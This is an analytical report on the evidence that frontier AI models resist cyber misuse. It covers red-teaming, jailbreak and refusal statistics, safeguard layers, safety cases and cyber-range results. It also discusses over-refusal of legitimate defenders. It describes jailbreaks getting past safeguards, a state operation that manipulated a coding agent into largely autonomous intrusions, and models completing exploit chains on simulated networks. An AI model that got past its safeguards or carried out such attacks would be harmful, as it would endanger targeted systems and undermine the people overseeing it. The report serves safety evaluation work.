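# Evidence that a frontier AI model resists cyber misuse: red-team results, exploit-chain tests and checks on safeguards

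## What has to be shown and what the terms mean

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are working code or steps that turn a flaw into unauthorised access or control. Developers sell these models to the public and argue that safeguards, meaning anything that limits misuse of a model, can keep this skill from attackers while leaving the rest of the model available to everyone else. The evidence therefore has to show that a company can release a model able to break into computers without giving attackers that ability.

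Two AI model launches in 2026 depended on evidence that the model resists cyber misuse. In June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a version of the company's Mythos model with cybersecurity tasks blocked. Anthropic had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put the model under export controls. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the decision was prompted partly by a warning from Amazon's chief executive that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards.

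OpenAI made the claim even more plainly in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a developer's safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards.

### Four claims in one

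Statements like these bundle together four claims:

- what the model can do with its safeguards off;
- whether the safeguards in the deployed product block it;
- whether the developer repaired the gaps that testers reported;
- whether the version that testers examined is the version the public uses.

Evidence for one of them does surprisingly little for the others, and a harmless example is the easiest way to see why. A port scanner is a program that lists which doors into a network stand open. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that a security team runs one to close the doors and a criminal runs the same one to walk through them. (They write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing.)

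Suppose testers set up a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. They ask a model a hundred times to scan a machine that, according to the request, belongs to somebody else, and the model declines ninety-eight times. Its refusal rate is 98%, but that doesn't measure whether it can write a working scanner. To find out, the testers run a safeguards-off test, in which they disable the misuse protections and ask again. The model might now map the whole range in a minute, or it might produce broken code, in which case the refusals weren't preventing any harm.

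The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a low score on a test of skill may only mean that the model declined to sit the test. On one set of biology questions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 48% as it stood and 63% after an adjustment for refusals. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.)

The clearest example of a capable model scoring low because it refuses requests is in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which gives completion rates on a set of advanced requests, such as privilege escalation and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%. But Sol did better than the Cyber model under the standard limit on turns on ExploitBench,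 which tests whether a model can develop a known browser-engine flaw into a full exploit. This suggests that the gap in completion rates is mostly due to refusals rather than skill.

### Breaking the safeguards

The testers on the range switch the safeguards back on and start red-teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or programs try, as an attacker would, to make a system fail. One tester finds a way of asking that reliably gets the model to produce the scan. This is a jailbreak, or bypass, a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A technique that also works across many other prohibited requests is a universal jailbreak. Each test sets its own threshold for "many", so "no universal jailbreak found" can mean quite different things in two reports.

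Scanning a system does not compromise it. Real intrusions usually need an exploit chain, a series of exploits or other attack steps in which each makes the next possible. The most valuable steps exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainer when somebody finds or uses them. A jailbreak that yields one step may therefore help an attacker a little or a great deal, depending on which step it is.

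The meaning of a red-team result also depends on the testers' access. Testers often get privileged access, which ordinary users lack. OpenAI told the outside firms that attacked Astra's safeguards which stage of the protection had blocked a request, and its own staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Failure by testers with that much help is stronger evidence for the safeguards than failure by outsiders without it. If the testers succeed, an outsider would probably have needed longer, but nobody can say how much longer.

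Whether testers attack the whole system or only part of it matters at least as much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises red teams to test systems as users will meet them, because parts that work alone can fail together. Developers also test the parts separately, and headlines tend to come from those tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and offered the figure as evidence of improvements to the model's own training. The system card's section on jailbreaks likewise reports tests of the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes there that these tests measure only one layer of protection.

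Such a refusal rate understates the protection because there are other safeguards besides the model, but it also overstates it because attackers try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be 0.915 to the tenth power, or about 41%. Real attempts are not independent, so that figure is only illustrative. Still, a claim about determined attackers should rest on a rate per attacker rather than a rate per request. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test counts this way, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allotted attempts.

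### Repairs and versions

When testers report a gap, the developer usually responds with a patch, and the claim that the patch works needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier stops that technique, but weaker evidence that it stops similar ones, which need separate tests. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

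A repaired safeguard is evidence of resistance only to the extent that the version tested matches the version released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that this took six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the institute could not confirm whether the repair worked.

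A product name doesn't identify exactly what was tested, because a model and its safeguards can change under the same name. OpenAI cautions in the Astra system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and Anthropic expects the behaviour of Fable 5's classifiers to change with feedback.

### The layers

Developers stack several kinds of safeguard, on the theory that an attacker who gets through one will run into the next.

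Trained refusal is the model's own learned habit of declining harmful requests. Its weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability unchanged.

Classifiers are smaller automated systems that monitor requests, outputs or a model's internal signals and can block a response. On Astra, a fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a slower model, which determines whether to block the response.

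Account enforcement is based on patterns of activity over time, because a harmful project can consist of steps that are each permissible on their own. A suspicious account may face tighter limits, suspension or a ban.

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get, subject to identity checks, monitoring and limits on use. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, Astra completes 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that a flaw can be exploited), compared with 2.4% by default. Attackers therefore have a reason to steal trusted accounts, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

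### Defenders ask for the same things

Most people who ask about cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders, as Oathout and colleagues observe, and they need much of the same help as an attacker. This dual-use problem makes all these layers harder to build, and it determines which refusals count as correct.

Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited use covers ransomware and other tools that help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and exploit development, which are ordinary professional work under a contract but crimes without one. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, so the port scanner roughly fits this category. Benign use includes debugging, patching and log analysis.

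In the high-risk category, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and under what authority, which a classifier usually cannot tell from the prompt. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. OpenAI instead opened proof-of-concept work to vetted defenders on Astra itself. The same refusal can count as a success under one company's policy and an error under the other's, so comparing their refusal rates directly is close to meaningless.

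Excessive refusals hurt legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Because a developer could reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing everything, Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure and score what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for anyone. A realistic claim is therefore about how much harder and more expensive safeguards make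 misuse, and for whom.

### What makes evidence auditable

Evidence is auditable if it is recorded in a way that lets a qualified outsider trace, repeat or otherwise check it. A percentage in a launch post is not auditable on its own, even if the developer reported it honestly.

The record must begin by defining the threat. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they expect and what they assume about those attackers. Safeguards that stop an amateur may not slow a state's hacking unit, and if a test doesn't specify the attacker, no result can count as a failure. For the reasons above, the record must also identify the model and the safeguards by version.

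The pass mark also has to be set before the results are known. OpenAI's 91.5% is plainly better than 59%, but *Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate below which the company would have held the model back. Without one, readers can see that the safeguards improved but have to trust that they improved enough.

Logs let someone else repeat an attack or find out why it failed. OpenAI asks outside testers to submit records of their attacks for this purpose. The records should include failed attacks as well as successful ones, and how much effort went into testing when no attack succeeded. Anthropic reported in June that thousands of hours of red-teaming on Fable 5 had not produced a universal jailbreak. That figure is informative, but it combines hours from governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, and hours spent testing with privileged access aren't equivalent to hours without it.

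Finally, the checker needs both access and independence, but people with one often lack the other. A developer's employees can see everything but have an obvious interest in the answer, while an outside researcher without that interest can see almost nothing through an ordinary account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Developers can also set out all their reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example.

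### Why some of it has to stay private

Each of these conditions favours publishing more, but here that can do damage, because the log of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. Publishing the proof can also raise the jailbreak's score on Anthropic's draft severity scale, which gives the full score for discoverability to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

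OpenAI published only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report on Astra and withheld details that attackers might use. It also left product names and exploit mechanics out of the published results of its tests of Astra's capabilities, because the affected software might still be unpatched.

A software flaw mostly stops being sensitive once users have installed the fix. After Google repaired a flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found in Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI could name it, and anyone can now look it up as CVE-2026-15903. But a classifier's design stays useful to attackers for as long as the classifier runs, and probably longer if its successor is similar. Evidence that a model is dangerous therefore tends to become public eventually, while the best evidence that its safeguards work may never be released.

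Secrecy can also hide weak evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding dangerous details or embarrassing results. The UK institute proposes that developers show their full justification to relevant third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version. The redacted version can still report the number of attempts, how many succeeded, which version of the system was attacked and what access the testers had, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

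## Written standards for sufficient evidence

The AI Security Institute published the fullest official guidance on proving that safeguards work, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, in February 2025. The guidance applies to any kind of misuse, has five steps, and came with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer first turns its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. For example, if its usage policy forbids people to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so, and a test can show that the safeguards fail to meet this requirement. Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The AI Security Institute sorts these into system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep attackers out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the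 other two working as attacks change. These categories do not include protection against theft of the model.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence by red-teaming the whole system or its parts, running fixed sets of test requests, and carrying out automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence or assess what the developer produced. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular retesting, because safeguards can weaken as new jailbreaks appear.

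Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan are enough, and writes a justification. The institute doesn't specify how much is enough, so a developer that sets itself a modest requirement can follow all five steps and end up with modest safeguards. An outsider who reads the justification can at least see that this happened. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes the same gap in another field, where there is "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

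### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to show how a developer could work out how much evidence is enough. Three of the six authors work at the UK institute. Their safety case is for a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

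The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected large-scale harm. T might be measured in deaths a year or in money. Three claims support this: the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm; the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below T; and the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

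To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so in the main test red-teamers only learn when they would have lost an account, and have time added to their total. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

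Clymer and colleagues set rules to keep incentives from distorting the test. Red-teamers earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the developer, and the people who build the safeguards don't see the test requests. Without such rules, red-teamers might be slow because they lack motivation, even if the safeguards are weak.

The time needed to jailbreak a model is a useful measure because it varies so much between systems. The AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

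The next step converts time into risk. For any situation, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds.

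The red team's results enter through p(t). If a novice can use Q answers a day, then r answers from an unprotected assistant take r/Q days. Safeguards add an evasion time E(r), so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Clymer and colleagues' experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. In an example that combines this limit with invented figures, an attempt needs 90 answers and the red team's curves put the time needed to evade the safeguards at 60 days. The novice would then take 90 days to get as far as they would have in 30 with an unprotected assistant. If most novices give up before day 90, the safeguards have removed most of the added risk, even though they can be evaded.

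### After release

Far more people look for weaknesses in a public product than work on any red team, so Clymer and colleagues add three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T. After release, the developer keeps red-teaming, and the red team may search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

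Whether responding within a month is fast enough depends on how quickly harm builds up. The authors simulated a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards on a chosen day. From then on, novices who are partway through an attempt progress as if the assistant had no safeguards. With the example settings, the risk crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month does so at least two months before that point. The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on settings they chose, not on measurements of a real system.

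The example comes from biology, although the authors present the method as general. They define the attempts in their equations as "PPP synthesis" (PPP usually stands for potential pandemic pathogen), and parts of their argument concern people who want to develop pathogens.

The example has slack because a novice needs weeks or months of help, whereas an attacker who gets a working exploit may be able to use it the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues say that one month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Hacking also offers many routes to harm, so a representative set of requests is harder to write. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing malware tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the theory that people who can't jailbreak the model for those probably can't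 do it for the rest. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, likewise covers cyber misuse in a separate appendix from chemical and biological misuse.

The paper describes its calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but better than no model. That seems right, but several branches of the safety case, including the one for the parameters, end in "expert assessment". The calculation may be most useful for showing outsiders which guesses to challenge.

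### What the developers agree on

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports how far the companies have got with cyber in particular. Each member has published a framework, a policy for managing severe risks, with capability thresholds for cyber. These were the main ones in January 2026:

| Company | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
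| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels; at "High", meaningful help for low-to-medium-skilled attackers in highly disruptive attacks |
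| OpenAI | "High": removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. "Critical": working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a broad goal |

These thresholds repeatedly describe two kinds of model, one that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks and one that carries out whole attacks by itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security in a target, so each developer uses its own judgement. Most of the frameworks also concentrate on low-skilled attackers and leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most damage.

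The Forum describes testing models with the safeguards off, with them on, and as close to release as possible. Each test format has known faults. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model solves hacking puzzles, the solutions may have been in the model's training data. Developers also give their models different tools for these exercises, which makes scores hard to compare. Cyber ranges are more realistic but may have no defenders. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top.

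There isn't much common ground in the choice of benchmarks either. Of the nine that the Forum lists from its members' publications, seven appear under only one company, and none under more than three. (The list is not exhaustive.)

A single result rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Forum, the companies' own association, recommends that developers judge from several kinds of evidence together. But it says it "remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed". This statement concerns only the first half of the problem, which is whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

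The Forum says less about the second half, whether the safeguards are good enough. It recommends no particular combination of safeguards, says that many need more research to confirm that they work, and leaves jailbreak prevention out of its survey of mitigations. It names standard ways to test safeguards under attack among the "critical needs" for future work. Its appendix lists some forty public documents with cyber evaluations, and only five are labelled "safeguard evaluation". Most of the others cover tests of what models can do.

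### Marks for the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its authors work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. On each criterion, a framework scores between 0%, for no mention, and 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

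Anthropic came first with 34% overall, OpenAI had 33%, the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria that concern evidence for safeguards produced these marks:

| What the framework should promise | Marks |
|---|---|
| A description of what the safeguards must achieve | OpenAI 75%, Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| A measurable target for the safeguards | Nobody above 10% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet their target | Nobody above 25%, which six companies reached |
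| Outside verification that they do | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
| Monitoring of whether protections still work | Anthropic and OpenAI 43%, six companies at 10% or less |
| Outside repetition of the stress tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, nine companies at 10% or less |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | 0% for all twelve |

The second row bears most directly on sufficiency. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments of the form "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" and found none. They calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, but its peers offer almost nothing to copy on this one. A company could also score well with a poor target, such as a success rate per request instead of the time a persistent attacker needs.

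OpenAI, which scored 25%, lists tests it might run on its safeguards but does not commit to running them. Meta, which also scored 25%, commits to stress-testing, but only for models that it is not considering for external release.

The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic also let the standard change in response to what competitors do. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own added risk would be small and it might lower the safeguards it required. This is coherent in terms of marginal harm, but it means that a rival's actions could make previously insufficient evidence sufficient.

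Stelling and colleagues make clear that these marks are for written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They graded only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers. They checked whether a framework describes a process but could not check whether the process is any good. Two analysts can reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they graded. These limitations give little reason to doubt the zeros, because seeing that a commitment is absent takes little judgement.

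### Objections from safety engineers

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where UK practice goes back to 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have adopted the name and prestige of safety cases without enough of the method. Their criticism is mainly of general proposals for AI safety cases, including a 2024 paper that Clymer also led, but much of it applies to the misuse example too.

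Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI developers write safety cases. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to write one for a finished model at release, when the argument amounts to a claim that testers failed to find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the case. The equivalent for an AI model would include choices about training data and methods, a log of known hazards with a person responsible for each, and a named owner who accepts whatever risk remains.

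They also object to gaps in the reasoning. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A refusal rate presented without such an argument has the same gap. The danger is what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made.

The case by Clymer and colleagues continues after release, with constant red-teaming and a deadline for repairs, so it meets half of the objection about timing. The other half still applies because the case takes the dangerous model as given and contains no argument about whether the developer should have trained it differently. For hacking, a developer could reply that the skills are dual-use and that it can't simply design out skills its legitimate customers pay for. The Forum describes attempts to remove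 specific capabilities from a model as still largely experimental. Feakins and colleagues accept in general that engineers cannot eliminate every hazard, but they would still want a record of what the developer tried and why it stopped.

Other critics would drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who fear that one compelling case would let a developer stop testing. The engineers answer that both criticisms describe safety cases done badly, because a proper one gathers evidence throughout development and nobody stops evaluating a safety-critical system once it is in use. This is a fair account of the method, but commercial pressure at launch would tempt a company to prepare its safety case badly.

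Feakins and colleagues also admit that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work on systems as unpredictable as frontier models, and that AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other industries derive their requirements. Their worked example covers deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a full safety case of this kind has yet to be written for cyber misuse.

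### What 832 banned accounts can show

All these standards call for monitoring after release, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) shows what this monitoring can reveal. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

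Most of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, working through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic's scoring system rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Activity also moved towards the later stages of an attack, as phishing became less common and searching for valid accounts inside a compromised system became more common.

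Data like these can correct a threat model in ways that laboratory tests cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's longer account of the work, questions the assumption that an attacker's range of techniques reveals the risk. The least skilled people in the data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is presumably this small because the model supplied what the novices didn't know. This supports the companies' concern with low-skilled attackers. But most of the help was with familiar methods. TechTarget reported from Verizon's analysis of Anthropic's data that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Zero-day discovery, the main focus of the capability thresholds, was at most a small part of what these attackers did.

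The study is much weaker evidence that safeguards work. Each ban shows that account enforcement caught somebody, often after the model had already helped. Nobody knows how many attackers went uncaught, so the data can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The data also can't show what the attackers would have managed with a search engine or another company's model, and estimating uplift requires that comparison.

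The sample is biased because Anthropic included only the banned accounts on which it had enough detail for a thorough assessment, and more active attackers probably leave more detail. The rise from 33% to 56% may well reflect more dangerous use, as Anthropic believes, but better detection or richer records in the second half of the year could also explain part of it.

Counting ATT&CK techniques can obscure the most serious cases. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation that had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into trying to break into targets around the world with little human direction. The operation used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a technique count similar to that of many medium-risk accounts. Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because the model was running much of the attack itself, which ATT&CK has no entry for. A safety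 case built on the published example would also have left out these attackers, because that example covers novices with less than $30,000.

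## The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can run a whole attack by themselves by letting them try on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. It does this with the cooperation of the models' developers. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with separate hacking puzzles, and now also with cyber ranges, where a single attempt can take a day or more.

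### From puzzles to networks

The puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, each with a hidden "flag" to retrieve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a suite of 95 challenges at four levels of difficulty. Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones.

No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In an AISI comparison soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's own score fell by more than that difference between the two reports.

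AISI also uses puzzles of this sort to estimate how long a task a model can handle, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, counting only tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI ran out of puzzles long enough to challenge them, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length.

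Harder puzzles would postpone this problem, but a puzzle still tests one skill at a time. An intruder in a real network has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can make all the later steps useless. A model could therefore be excellent at each step and still fail to complete the attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 hosts (individual machines) spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with a connection but no login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

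"Cooling Tower" is a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and has seven steps.

AISI ran The Last Ones ten times for the strongest models, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap on the puzzles. AISI measures how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser scoring of the same range that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

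The step count is useful because most attempts fail. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps, about halfway through the network.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, so the test showed almost nothing about how either model would handle the industrial equipment.

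The table lists the full completions that AISI reported in spring 2026, in order. The last column gives the success rates on The Last Ones that are statistically compatible with each result.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | 95% interval for The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | none | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
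| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | none reported | 7% to 65% |

The newer checkpoint, a later saved version of Mythos Preview, was the first model to solve Cooling Tower. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. A developer that tests one checkpoint and ships a later one may therefore underestimate what the shipped model can do. The two GPT-5.5 results may also come from different versions, since The Decoder calls the OpenAI model in the later results GPT-5.5-Cyber.

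### How little ten runs can settle

The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of AISI's 10 attempts, which puts its long-run success rate at an estimated 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model that really succeeds 7% of the time has about a 2.5% chance of finishing three or more times in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 65% of the time has about the same chance of finishing three times or fewer. The data therefore fit a model that rarely succeeds about as well as one that succeeds more often than not.

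The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one, which is weak evidence that it was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least that large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower also suggests it was better, and AISI's judgement that it was stronger is probably right, but 10 runs each are too few to show by how much.

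More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. Thirty successes in a hundred runs would give an interval of about 21% to 40% for the success rate. AISI's runs are long, and each can use up to 100 million tokens, so doing a hundred for every checkpoint of every model would be very expensive.

The exact success rate may not matter much to someone worried about attacks, because even at 7%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. This holds only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. That was true on the early ranges, which had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. On a monitored network, defenders could detect the first clumsy attempt and block any further ones.

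AISI also found that performance was still improving when Mythos Preview reached the 100-million-token limit. A run that failed within that budget might therefore have succeeded for an attacker with more money or patience.

### Zero Energy

AISI had put weaknesses in the early ranges for the models to find, and nobody had seriously tried to protect these networks. For this reason, AISI wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

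Zero Energy, which AISI reported on 1 December 2026, is a harder test. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated security software runs on the machines.

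The largest change is that AISI planted no route through the network for a model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can discover an attack path by itself and then exploit it.

The models began with a connection to the network but no account in the company's domains, and with one instruction, to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

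| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

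Twelve runs is hardly more than ten, but success in every run is much more informative than a mixed result. The 95% interval is about 74% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and about 72% to 100% for 11 in 11. So both Astra models reliably solve this range, as AISI set it up, and the newer one takes well under half the time and costs less than half as much.

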